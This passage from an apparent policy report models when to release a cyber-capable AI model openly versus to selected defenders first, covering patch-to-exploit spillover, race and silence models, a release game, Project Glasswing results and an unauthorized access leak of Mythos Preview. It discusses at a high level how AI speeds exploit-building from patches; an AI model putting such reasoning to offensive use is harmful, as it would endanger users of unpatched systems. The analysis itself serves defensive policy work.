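F(λ) = λ/(λ + ρ)

F is the share of the discounted future in which a group has a substitute for the model, so it is higher the sooner the group gets one. At the baseline, F is 0.73 for attackers and 0.67 for defenders. Withholding the model therefore deprives attackers of the capability for 27% of the discounted future, and defenders for 33%. Commey calls this pattern access inversion.

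The waiting rates quantify an older idea. Shevlane and Dafoe describe research by Shapiro and Siegel, which found that the effect of disclosing security information depends on how likely attackers are to have the knowledge already and on how well a government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. λ_S is a version of the first condition that changes over time. For the second, Commey uses a separate rate, μ, at which selected defenders turn early access into working protection. Its baseline value is 2.5 per year, so defenders take about five months on average.

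### From capability to welfare

A defender who has the model gains some capability directly, which Commey writes as q_D. Defenders also gain from each other's participation. The total is

d = q_D + ηn

where n is the policy's reach among defenders, from 0 to 1, and η is how much wide participation adds. With q_D = 0.95 and η = 0.55, d is 1.049 under controlled access, where n is only 0.18, and 1.5 under open release, where n is 1. A defender-first window, with n = 0.48, falls between them at 1.214.

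Reach is low under controlled access because the developer admits only some defenders. For example, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, in November 2026, and security teams apply for it through the Daybreak programme.

The baseline sets the friction that safeguards cause for defenders, f, at 13%, which lowers d from 1.5 to 1.305.

In the simplest version of the welfare model, each unit of attacker capability causes α of harm a year, and each unit of defender capability prevents β. Attackers with access to the AI model have 1.10 units. Opportunistic misuse causes a further 0.62 of harm a year when nothing deters it. Safeguards on an open model deter 62% of that misuse, and controlled access prevents 96%. The welfare model then adds the other benefits of access, such as innovation, and subtracts a one-time loss if the release is irreversible.

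The table compares controlled access and open weights with safeguards, using the baseline inputs and setting α and β to 1. Positive entries add to welfare. The irreversible loss is 0.38, equivalent to 0.133 a year at the baseline discount rate.

| Yearly amount | Controlled access | Open with safeguards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other benefits | 0.080 | 0.340 | +0.260 |
| Harm that defenders prevent | 0.699 | 1.305 | +0.606 |
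| Harm by sophisticated attackers | −0.804 | −1.100 | −0.296 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.025 | −0.236 | −0.211 |
| Irreversible loss | 0 | −0.133 | −0.133 |
| Total | −0.049 | 0.176 | +0.226 |

The entries for controlled access are smaller partly because attackers and defenders spend some of the time without a substitute. For example, the entry of 0.699 is 1.049 units of defence multiplied by F(λ_D), or 0.67. Dividing the total difference of 0.226 by the discount rate gives open release a lifetime advantage of 0.645. Most of the case for open release comes from the extra defence in the second row.

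### When open release overtakes control

Only one row of the table depends on how quickly sophisticated attackers can get a substitute. Releasing the model would give them nearly all of their 1.10 units of capability if they would otherwise wait decades for a substitute, but almost none if they would have one next week anyway. Commey proves that the advantage of open release always rises with λ_S, so there can be at most one threshold, λ_S*, above which open release beats control.

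At the baseline values in the table, the differences outside the attackers' row add up to 0.522, so open release beats control as long as the loss from attackers' earlier access is less than 0.522 a year. This holds when F(λ_S) is above 0.526, or equivalently when λ_S is above 0.39. At that threshold, sophisticated attackers would take about 2.6 years on average to get a substitute, compared with 13 months in the baseline.

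For some inputs, there is no threshold in attacker speed. Severe opportunistic misuse or a large irreversible loss can make control better no matter how fast attackers are, and large enough benefits can make open release better even when attackers are slow.

Knowing that attackers get substitutes faster than defenders also isn't enough to conclude that release gives defenders more capability than it gives attackers. In one of Commey's cases, attackers get substitutes four times as fast as defenders but can do five times as much with the model. Over one year, release adds 0.677 units of capability for attackers and 0.607 for defenders.

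### The baseline ranking

A straight line misses something about security. When defenders are already well ahead, extra defence prevents little additional harm, and when attackers are ahead, each further step does more damage. For the full comparison of four policies, Commey therefore uses a curve:

harm = (1/1.6) × ln(1 + e^(1.6 × gap))

The gap is attacker capability minus defender capability, plus a starting advantage of 0.05 for attackers. On the curve, yearly harm increases by 0.32 when the gap rises from −1 to 0, and by 0.68 when it rises from 0 to 1. Harm also can't fall below zero on the curve, as it can on the straight line.

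The defender-first window has the highest welfare at the baseline, −1.067, followed closely by open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and open weights with few restrictions −1.955. The units have no meaning outside the model, so only the order and the differences matter. The best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the paper's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

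A window of exclusive access can protect people only if the selected defenders deploy something before attackers catch up. In the baseline, they have a 72% chance of doing so during a 1.72-year window. If defenders took two years on average to deploy and attackers took three months to catch up, a one-year window would have only an 11% chance of success, and making it permanent would barely raise that chance. The length of exclusive access is therefore a poor measure of how much protection a programme produces.

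Commey tested the ranking by recalculating it for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread over chosen ranges. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values the analyst chooses to test, so they are not probabilities. When Commey repeated the test with narrower ranges, controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges it ranked first in 32.3%, nearly level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4%.

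In the main scan, controlled access won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Faster attackers had a weaker effect, lowering controlled access's share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Safeguarded release's share rose from 26.8% in the lowest quarter of the range for η, the benefit of wide participation, to 60.4% in the highest. This heavy dependence on η is a reason to look closely at anything that reduces the value of defensive work.

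### The missing term

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may also advance attackers' capabilities, sometimes unpredictably. A welfare model of release can represent this spillover with one additional term. This report adds that term, so neither it nor any figure below that uses a spillover comes from Commey.

Whenever defenders are active, they produce d units of defensive capability. By the definition of the spillover coefficient, attackers then gain s × d units, which do αs × d of harm a year in the straight-line version. Defenders still prevent β × d. The net value of their work is

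βd − αsd = β(1 − ωs)d

where ω, the *exchange rate*, is α/β: the harm done by one unit of attacker capability divided by the harm prevented by one unit of defender capability. If ω is 2 and s is 0.2, each unit of defence is worth 60% of what the original model assumes. At s = 0.5 it is worth nothing, and above that it does more harm than good. In general, defence becomes harmful when s is greater than 1/ω.

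Ordinary patching is probably far from doing net harm. The experiment in which the AI agent Codex attacked programs with and without their patches gave a rough estimate of 0.15 for s. At that value, patching would do net harm only if a unit of attacker capability did almost seven times as much harm as a unit of defender capability prevents.

The extension assumes that attackers gain at the same moment as defenders, and that s is the same under every policy, whether or not attackers have an AI model to read patches with. These are strong assumptions.

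### What the spillover does to open release

Adding the term changes the advantage of open release over controlled access by

−(αs/ρ) × [(1 − f)d_open − F(λ_D)d_control]

The first term in the bracket is the defence that open release produces, after friction. The second is the defence that control produces, allowing for the time defenders spend without a substitute. At the baseline, the bracket is 1.305 − 0.699 = 0.606, which matches the second row of the table. Open release produces nearly twice as much defence as control, so attackers have nearly twice as much to learn from.

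That is why the sign is negative. The spillover would favour open release only if control produced more defence, and at the baseline that would require safeguards that blocked more than 53% of defenders' work.

Open release's yearly advantage over control is 0.226 when s is zero and falls by 0.061 for each 0.1 increase in s, disappearing at s ≈ 0.37. At s = 0.15, the value from the Codex experiment, open release would still have an advantage, but it would be 40% smaller.

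The spillover also raises λ_S*, so attackers have to be faster before release is the better choice.

| s | λ_S* | Attackers' average wait at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 2.6 years |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 8.5 months |

Above s ≈ 0.86, the threshold no longer exists, and control is better than release even if attackers already have a substitute. In the original welfare model, such a substitute is a strong reason for release, because withholding the AI model takes nothing away from those attackers and may leave defenders without a tool. The spillover weakens this argument because a state with its own AI model can still learn from other people's patches. But that state could also have found many of the flaws itself, which would make s lower.

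Another of Commey's results needs a similar correction. The paper proves that if participation is wide enough under open release, raising η increases the advantage of open release over control. With a spillover, each increase in η adds only 1 − ωs times as much to that advantage. A developer can't justify open release just by arguing that more defenders will participate, because the value of their participation depends on how much of their work also helps attackers.

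### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Changing one assumption at a time in the straight-line version, with the rest at the baseline, moves the break-even far from 0.37, so the figure is easy to misuse.

| Change to the baseline | s at which open release loses its lead over control |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| Attacker capability does 50% more harm (ω = 1.5) | 0.09 |
| Attacker capability does half as much harm (ω = 0.5) | 1.23 |
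| Opportunistic misuse is 50% higher | 0.20 |
| Open release's lead in other benefits is half as large | 0.16 |
| Attackers wait 6 months on average | 0.59 |
| Attackers and defenders both wait 6 months | 0.40 |
| The discount rate is 5% a year | 0.92 |

The exchange rate has such a large effect because, if attacker capability does more harm, both the attackers' own use of the model and whatever they learn from defenders become more harmful. With ω at 1.5, a spillover smaller than the Codex estimate would be enough to reverse the ranking of these two policies.

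The low discount rate helps open release mainly because the one-time loss counts for less against a longer future. This may favor open release too much, since the loss from a lasting danger should also grow when the future counts for more. Increasing the loss in proportion gives a break-even of 0.57. Commey kept the discount rate fixed in every scan, so the scans don't show how much the rate matters.

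Two reports give some evidence about the waiting times. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on an index kept by Epoch AI. If attackers could use an open model as soon as it came out, they would wait about half as long as the baseline assumes.

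When attackers and defenders both wait six months for substitutes, the break-even is 0.40, hardly different from the baseline, because release gives both groups less that they couldn't get anyway. The table shows that a shorter wait would favor open release if only attackers benefited, but defenders can download the same substitutes.

Neither study measures how long a particular group waits. A small hospital may lack the hardware to run a model that a criminal group is already using, and attackers can steal a closed model before any open one matches it. Claude Mythos Preview was a much larger advance than most, and AISI's results predate any open-weight equivalent of it.

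### The same term in the curved version

In the version with curved harm, defenders narrow the gap between the two sides' capabilities by d, and the spillover lets attackers widen it again by s × d. The only change to the calculation is therefore to multiply d by 1 − s. This assumes an exchange rate of 1, meaning that a one-unit gain for attackers cancels a one-unit gain for defenders.

The table gives the welfare of each policy for three values of s. The window stays at 1.72 years throughout.

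| Policy | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | −1.350 | −1.693 |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | −1.477 | −1.920 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | −1.669 | −1.910 |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | −2.316 | −2.779 |

The spillover lowers welfare under every policy, because defenders are active under all of them. Welfare falls least under controlled access, which overtakes safeguarded release at s ≈ 0.39 and is narrowly ahead at s = 0.4.

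With a substantial spillover, the window still ranks first, and its lead over safeguarded release grows from 0.045, nearly a tie, to 0.227. While the window is open, fewer defenders are working, so attackers learn less from them, and sophisticated attackers still have to find a substitute. Controlled access would overtake the window only at about s = 0.7. Letting the developer choose a new window length for each s makes little difference. At s = 0.4, for example, extending the window to the two-year limit improves welfare by only 0.004.

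Releasing the model with few restrictions remains the worst choice at every spillover value. In the straight-line version, the spillover makes safeguards look better by comparison, because some of the defensive work they block would also have helped attackers. This effect nearly disappears in the curved version, where the gap between the two open policies stays between 0.84 and 0.86. This is because the spillover weakens defence, which moves harm onto a steeper part of the curve and makes the defensive work that safeguards block more valuable.

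The spillover could also change many results in the 2,048-point scan, where the median difference between the best and second-best policies was 0.227. At the baseline, a spillover of 0.2 reduces safeguarded release's lead over control by 0.155. Where those two policies rank highest, a change of that size would often be enough to reverse their order. Finding out how often would require a new scan with s as an additional input.

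### Why the break-even points differ

Control overtakes safeguarded release at s ≈ 0.37 with straight-line harm and at s ≈ 0.39 with curved harm. Benefits, opportunistic misuse and the irreversible loss are the same in both versions, and together they put open release 0.239 behind control. Open release leads only because it produces a better balance between attackers and defenders, so it loses its lead when the spillover reduces the value of that improvement to 0.239.

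The better balance is worth 0.884 with straight-line harm and 0.587 with curved harm. The curve reduces the spillover's effect by a larger proportion. Each 0.1 of s lowers the value of open release by 0.173 in the straight-line version and by an average of 0.089 in the curved one. This is because the curve is about half as steep as the straight line when the two sides are roughly level, so a small shift towards attackers does about half as much harm. If both had shrunk in the same proportion, open release would lose its lead at a lower s in the curved version, because it has the same 0.239 to make up in both.

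The better balance itself loses less of its value because, under control, there can be a period when sophisticated attackers have a substitute and defenders don't. This period accounts for 16% of the discounted future at the baseline, but 35% of the harm from the capability gap, because the curve is steep when attackers are far ahead. The spillover can't make this period worse, since defenders without a model produce nothing for attackers to learn from. Control therefore causes a large amount of harm that stays the same at every value of s.

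The two break-even points could be much further apart with other inputs, so their closeness here is not evidence that the true value is near 0.4. If an assessor estimated s to be between 0.2 and 0.6, better evidence on the exchange rate and on misuse would probably help more than a better harm curve in choosing between these two policies.

### A rival model in which attackers read the patches

At least one other recent model of release decisions includes a spillover. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) treats release as a game in which a developer decides how long defenders have a new AI model before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a flaw, build and test a patch, publish it and wait for users to install it. Attackers can find the flaw themselves and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it to the flaw.

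Attackers in this game relied on the patch up to 21% of the time when there was one flaw to exploit, and up to 54% when there were two. Yet when Landolt and colleagues varied each of the game's five capability rates, defenders' welfare depended most on how fast defenders tested and built patches, and least on how fast attackers could reverse-engineer them. Attackers who were slow at reading patches could usually build an exploit from their own discovery of the flaw instead.

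A spillover can therefore be common without doing much harm. If attackers used patches for 54% of their exploits, an assessor who set s at 0.54 would be assuming that none of those attackers had another way in.

Landolt and colleagues may still understate the harm, because defenders in their game can see exactly how far attackers have got and time their patches accordingly, which real defenders can't do. The game also includes no more than three flaws at once, and the capability rates are estimates from a panel of five experts, all simulated by the language model GPT-5.1.

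The game's results agree with the extended version of Commey's model on policy. Giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which model the developer was releasing. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days, which reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. This head start is much shorter than the 1.72 years in Commey's baseline. Landolt and colleagues don't treat their figure as precise either, because it depends on a cost of delay that they could not measure.

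## Modelling the race between a published fix and its exploit

A constant spillover coefficient, s, leaves out timing. Two fixes with the same s can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether users install them before attackers build an exploit.

### A simple race

The race described here is an illustration with invented rates. Suppose that systems install a published fix at rate c and that attackers build an exploit from it at rate e. As in Commey's model, the chance of either event in the next day never changes, so the average waits are 1/c and 1/e. The exploit arrives before a given system's update with probability e/(e + c). When it does, the system remains unpatched for another 1/c days on average, because under a constant rate the time it has already waited makes no difference. Multiplying the two gives

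exposed time per system = e/[c(e + c)]

| Average time to install | Average time to build the exploit | Exposed time per system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 24 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days |
| 15 days | 1 day | 14 days |
| 62 days | 1 day | 61 days |

The last row uses the average wait that a constant rate implies for Verizon's median patching time of 43 days.

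Attackers who can already build exploits quickly gain little from getting faster. If they cut the time to build one from a day to an hour, exposure would rise by less than a day, because it can never exceed the time users take to install the fix. Defenders can still reduce exposure a lot by installing fixes sooner. Halving the installation time to 15 days would more than offset a drop in exploit-building time from a month to a day.

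Exposure also peaks sooner when the exploit is developed faster. If installing the fix and developing the exploit both take 30 days on average, the expected share of systems that are unpatched and face a working exploit peaks at 25%, about three weeks after publication. If the exploit takes one day on average and installation still takes 30, the share peaks at 86%, three to four days after publication.

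### Would silence be safer?

Suppose instead that the developer tells nobody about the flaw and publishes no fix. Attackers then have to find it themselves, which they do at rate g. Once they have, every system is exposed and stays exposed, because there is nothing to install. Over H days, the expected exposure is

H − [1 − exp(−gH)]/g

| Average time for attackers to find the flaw | Exposed time in the first year of silence |
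|---|---|
| 1 year | 134 days |
| 3 years | 55 days |
| 6 years | 29 days |
| 10 years | 18 days |
| 12 years | 15 days |

By comparison, publishing a fix that attackers can exploit in a day leads to 29 days of exposure. That is much better than silence if attackers would take a year on average to find the flaw, but worse if they would take ten. When building an exploit from a patch took a month, publishing led to only 15 days of exposure and was the better choice even for a flaw that would take ten years to find. Faster exploits therefore make silence look attractive for flaws that are hard to find.

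The advantage of silence doesn't last, because the exposure from publishing stops growing once users have updated, while the exposure from silence keeps growing. For the ten-year flaw, silence becomes worse after about 15 months, and after two years it has led to 68 days of exposure. Silence makes most sense for software that its owners will soon replace, or as a short delay while the developer prepares a fix.

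The exposure from a short delay depends heavily on g. Many people who report flaws give the vendor 90 days before they publish. Over those 90 days, the expected exposure is about 1 day if attackers take 10 years on average to find the flaw, 10 days if they take a year, and 61 days if they take a month.

### How quickly do attackers find the same flaw?

Older evidence covers much of the range in the table. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses RAND's study of secret zero-days, which found that exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. If attackers took that long on average to find a flaw, the first year of silence would come to 25 days, close to the break-even. But RAND measured how long the flaws took to become public, and an intelligence agency that finds a flaw may also keep it secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group,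 Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, puts the average shelf life closer to one year.

The rate of rediscovery may also not be constant. Herr and colleagues found that, for Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the original disclosure. A new technique or a recent flaw may draw several people to the same code at the same time. If so, a flaw that a defender has just found is more likely to be rediscovered in the next few weeks than its long-run average rate suggests.

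The duplicate reports that Linux maintainers receive suggest that AI has greatly raised g. In the same mailing-list discussion as Greg KH, Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that Samba had received more than one report for about a third of its valid security bugs. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in two years, according to Tom's Hardware.

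Bagnall also pointed out that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so AI raises e as well. In the simple race, speeding up exploit-building and independent discovery by the same factor favours publishing. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a patch and ten years to find the flaw alone. Publishing then left users exposed to attack for 15 days, and a year of silence left them exposed for 18. If AI makes attackers ten times faster at both, exposure rises to 27 days with publishing and 134 with silence.

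It can be hard to tell which of the two rates accounts for a leak. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), jefftk describes a Linux flaw that Hyunwoo Kim reported in spring 2026. Kim published the fix without drawing attention to its security purpose, and told a closed list of engineers what it was for. Someone noticed the change, worked out what it meant and made the flaw public. But another researcher had independently reported the flaw nine hours after Kim, and according to The Decoder, the people who broke the five-day embargo had also found it independently. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

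Fixing a flaw without announcing it works only if attackers overlook the fix. When jefftk gave three AI models the full record of one such fix, all three identified it as a security fix. Given only the changed lines, one model classified it as certainly a security fix, one as probably and one as probably not. jefftk ran each model only once and included no ordinary changes, so the test doesn't show how often the models would mistake those for security fixes.

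### Most published flaws attract no known attack

Most disclosed flaws are never known to be exploited, although the race model assumes that someone always builds and uses an exploit. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 9,246 flaws that large firms, most of them technology companies, disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 2.39% of them, and in 57% of those cases the attacks had begun by the time the firm disclosed the flaw. Attackers are therefore known to have started exploiting only about 1% of the flaws after disclosure.

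If 1% of fixes lead to attacks, the 29 days of exposure shrink to an average of 0.3 days per fix. The figures for silence should also be reduced, but probably by less, because people who find a flaw in secret are often looking for something to attack with, while most people who read a patch are not. For the ten-year flaw, silence would remain better only if attackers used fewer than about one in 60 of the flaws they found, which could happen if AI tools gave them thousands to choose from. Otherwise, the simple race model makes publishing look worse than it is.

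### A game with two routes to an exploit

In the simple race, the developer chooses only whether to publish. The release game by Landolt and colleagues (GameSec, October 2026) adds the AI laboratory's choice of a defender-first window, during which attackers have to use the previous model. A window of zero is an immediate public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the previous model for all 48 weekly rounds of the game.

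Each week, defenders try one step towards a patch for one flaw, and attackers try one step towards an exploit for one flaw. Each step succeeds with a probability that depends on that side's AI model. Once attackers have an exploit, they can use it every week. A shipped patch gives attackers a second way to develop an exploit, even if they never found the flaw themselves.

A week of attacks on a flaw does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the fix, and less as more systems install it. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the last week and working out both sides' best moves in every possible position. They then compare the results for each window, subtracting a penalty for every week the laboratory delays public release.

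A panel of simulated experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, estimated the success rates from published benchmarks and the developers' own reports.

| Step | Weekly success with Claude Opus 4.6 | Weekly success with Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit without the patch | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from the patch | 17% | 29% |
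| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

These are judgements about how benchmark scores translate into weekly progress, not measurements. They look slow for reading patches, since even an attempt that is certain to succeed takes a week in the game, while Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour in Anthropic's tests.

Landolt and colleagues based their installation rate on a report by the security company Edgescan, which put the average time to fix a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days, or nine weeks. They set c at 0.11, so another 11% of all systems install the fix each week until every system has it after nine weeks. This treats the average as a maximum, and the average system in the game waits only about 31 days. If each unpatched system were instead equally likely to install the fix on any day, with an average wait of 63 days, 37%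 of systems would still be unpatched on the day when the game treats them all as safe. Edgescan has since reported an average of 54.81 days in 2025 for serious flaws in applications and their interfaces, which is still well above 31, so attackers probably have more time to use a patch than the game allows.

### Why a better model for everyone doesn't help

Giving both sides a better model made attacks more frequent in the game. Moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues' explanation is that defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, and that a better model doesn't make users install patches any faster.

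Each step takes, on average, one divided by its weekly success rate in weeks, so the panel's estimates show who tends to finish sooner. These times are for a single flaw, before any patch is available to attackers, and allow one week for shipping.

| AI models in use | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
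| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

With GPT-4o, defenders ship sooner on average despite having more steps. With later models, attackers pull ahead because the panel thought those models had improved most at building exploits. The success rate for that step rises more than sixfold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the rates for writing and testing patches roughly triple. The result therefore depends on the panel's view of recent models as well as on the number of steps. In the last row, a window puts defenders about a week and a half ahead instead of three weeks behind.

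Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, also found that speeding up both sides equally can leave defenders worse off. In their model, defenders find each flaw after a random delay and queue it for patching, while attackers working on a flaw attract others to it. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and their spare patching capacity (the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear).

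Suppose each active attacker attracts 1.5 others a week and attackers leave at a rate of 1 a week, so the group grows at a net rate of 0.5. Defenders find flaws at a rate of 1. If AI doubles the attraction rate to 3 and the defenders' discovery rate to 2, but attackers leave at the same rate as before, the net growth rate rises to 2, which equals the discovery rate. The expected number of exploits is then infinite. Most flaws would still attract a limited number of attacks, but a few would stay unpatched for so long, and attract so many attacks, that the average would be infinite.

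A patch in this model protects every system at once, so attackers can learn nothing useful from it. The queue still matters for the race after publication, because users also have limited capacity to install updates. By the same formula, an IT team that can install 10 updates a week and receives 8 will install each one half a week after it arrives, on average. If it receives 9.5, the average delay is two weeks. A programme that finds many more flaws could therefore lower c even if IT teams work as fast as before. Cosandal and colleagues show that, for a given total of discovery and patching capacity, defenders do best when their discovery rate equals their spare patching capacity.

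### Why the speed of reading patches hardly matters

Attackers in Landolt and colleagues' game used the patch route most when installation was slow. The route's share of exploits peaked much higher with two flaws than with one, because attackers could work on one flaw while defenders patched the other, then read that patch instead of searching for the second flaw. The route disappeared once c reached about 0.45, which means every system has the fix in just over two weeks. At that speed, almost no systems were still vulnerable by the time attackers had read the patch.

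The speed of reverse-engineering still mattered least of the five rates because, by the panel's estimates, attackers can build an exploit almost as quickly without the patch as with it. With Mythos Preview, defenders take about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker who spent that time looking for the same flaw would have a 98% chance of finding it. From there, building an exploit takes 3.8 weeks on average without the patch and 3.4 weeks with it, a difference of about three days.

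The patch helps attackers much more if they haven't already found the flaw, cutting the time they need from 7.1 weeks to 3.4. But such attackers are rare in the game, because the panel's estimates imply that attackers find a given flaw in about three weeks on average. In the simple race, silence was better than publishing only for flaws that attackers would take six years or more to find. We can therefore learn little from the game about hard-to-find flaws, for which spillover matters most. Some of Mythos Preview's discoveries may be such flaws, since other models rediscovered few of the six flaws in the small test described earlier.

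### How long the window should be

Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four releases, drawing the success rates at random from the range of the panel's estimates. This table covers the game with one flaw. The times to ship a patch follow from the panel's average rates.

| Change of model | Defenders' average time to ship a patch | Median best window | Range of the middle 80% of simulations | Average fall in attack frequency |
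|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 21 weeks | 25 weeks | 8–36 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 15 weeks | 19 weeks | 9–25 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 11 weeks | 2–15 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 9–15 weeks | 23% |

The best window is roughly as long as defenders need to ship a patch using the new model. It tends to be shorter for better models, because defenders finish sooner with them.

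Adding a second flaw to the game doubled the best window for Mythos Preview from 12 weeks to 24. Compared with immediate release, the 24-week window raised defenders' welfare by 3.48, equivalent to preventing about three and a half weeks of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Because one more flaw changed the window this much, such a small game can't show how long defenders would need for the thousands of flaws that Glasswing's members found.

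The best window length also depends on the penalty for each week of delay, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05. A 24-week window therefore carries a penalty of 1.2, about a third of the welfare gain. They chose 0.05 from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the full 48 weeks, so the choice partly guarantees a moderate answer. For this model, some window was better than immediate release at every penalty they examined, so the case for having a window is much stronger than the case for making it 24 weeks.

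Anthropic's actual window was shorter. It announced Glasswing on April 7, 2026, when some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and released Fable 5 nine weeks later, on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the first Mythos-level model for general use.

But this release was restricted, whereas the window in the game closes with an unrestricted one. Anthropic says that Fable 5 passes queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and that selected defenders received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. Mosk cites a US government test of exploit building in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. Attackers who couldn't get past the safeguards were therefore still well behind those defenders after June 9. The game doesn't allow for a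 restricted release, because attackers get either the whole model or nothing.

### Testing the game's assumptions

Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that letting both sides see each other's progress overstates how well defenders do. They argue that this doesn't affect the choice of window, because the protection comes from the difference in capability. That may be right, but the assumption does affect the spillover. Attackers probably gain more from real patches than from patches in the game, where defenders can ship each one when attackers are least able to use it.

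The payoffs are zero-sum, so attackers try to do as much damage as possible, regardless of the effort or expense. Landolt and colleagues describe the resulting harm as an upper bound, since a real attacker would sometimes decide that an attack wasn't worth the effort. A criminal gang that wants ransoms, for example, has no reason to attack a system whose owner can't pay. But the bound holds only if the game's other assumptions are true. If installation takes twice as long as the game assumes, or defenders can't see attackers coming, actual harm could exceed it. Attackers hurry and defenders hold back when they can't see each other, but that is a separate problem.

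The game also assumes that no attacker gets the new model before the window closes. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced. One was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had stolen from another company. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

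Even a small risk of leaks adds up over a long window. Suppose capable attackers have a 3% chance of getting the model each week. A 24-week window would then have a 48% chance of lasting to the end, and attackers would stay behind for about 17 weeks on average. A leak to one group is less harmful than a public release, but the game treats all attackers as a single player, so it can't represent the difference.

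Attackers can also catch up without a leak. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months (about 17 to 30 weeks) between closed and open-weight models, so a comparable open model could arrive before or after a 24-week window closed. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 then matched it within five months, at least for building exploits, which would have cut the last few weeks off the window.

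### What happened during Project Glasswing

Mosk's study comes closest to a real test of a defender-first window. It compares Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, with 13 large US organisations that had early access. The US organisations more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, adding about 36 flaws per organisation each month. If attackers had exploited the additional flaws as often as earlier ones, the number of exploited flaws should have risen too.

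The number of flaws exploited within three months of disclosure didn't noticeably change relative to large non-Chinese firms that lacked access at first, and stayed at roughly 6.5 a month. Public exploit code, by contrast, grew by about two-thirds, roughly in proportion to disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that promise the highest return. If so, each additional fix adds less spillover than the one before, at least until AI tools let attackers handle more targets.

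Mosk can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise. The count of zero-days didn't fall, so there is no direct evidence yet that defenders removed flaws attackers were about to use. Anthropic also chose which organisations got access, and the Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules.

The study provides little evidence about c or e. Vendors and Linux distributions fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Mosk couldn't observe when users installed the fixes. Only five flaws from the launch period were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure, which is too few to estimate how long attackers needed.

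## When attackers and defenders change their behaviour

Using a fixed spillover coefficient means assuming that defenders do a set amount of work and attackers gain a fixed fraction of it. In practice, defenders decide how much to spend on security, attackers decide how much effort to put into attacks, and each side's decision depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s in companies whose research also helps their competitors.

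### Research that helps a rival

A company that finds a cheaper way to make its product can rarely keep the method to itself, because competitors hire its engineers and take its products apart. In 1984, the economist Michael Spence showed that these spillovers have two opposing effects. Each company has less reason to do research when rivals share the benefit, but the industry needs less research in total to lower its costs, because companies don't have to repeat each other's work. The second effect is good for society only if the rival makes something people want, so lower costs for a criminal rival count as part of the harm.

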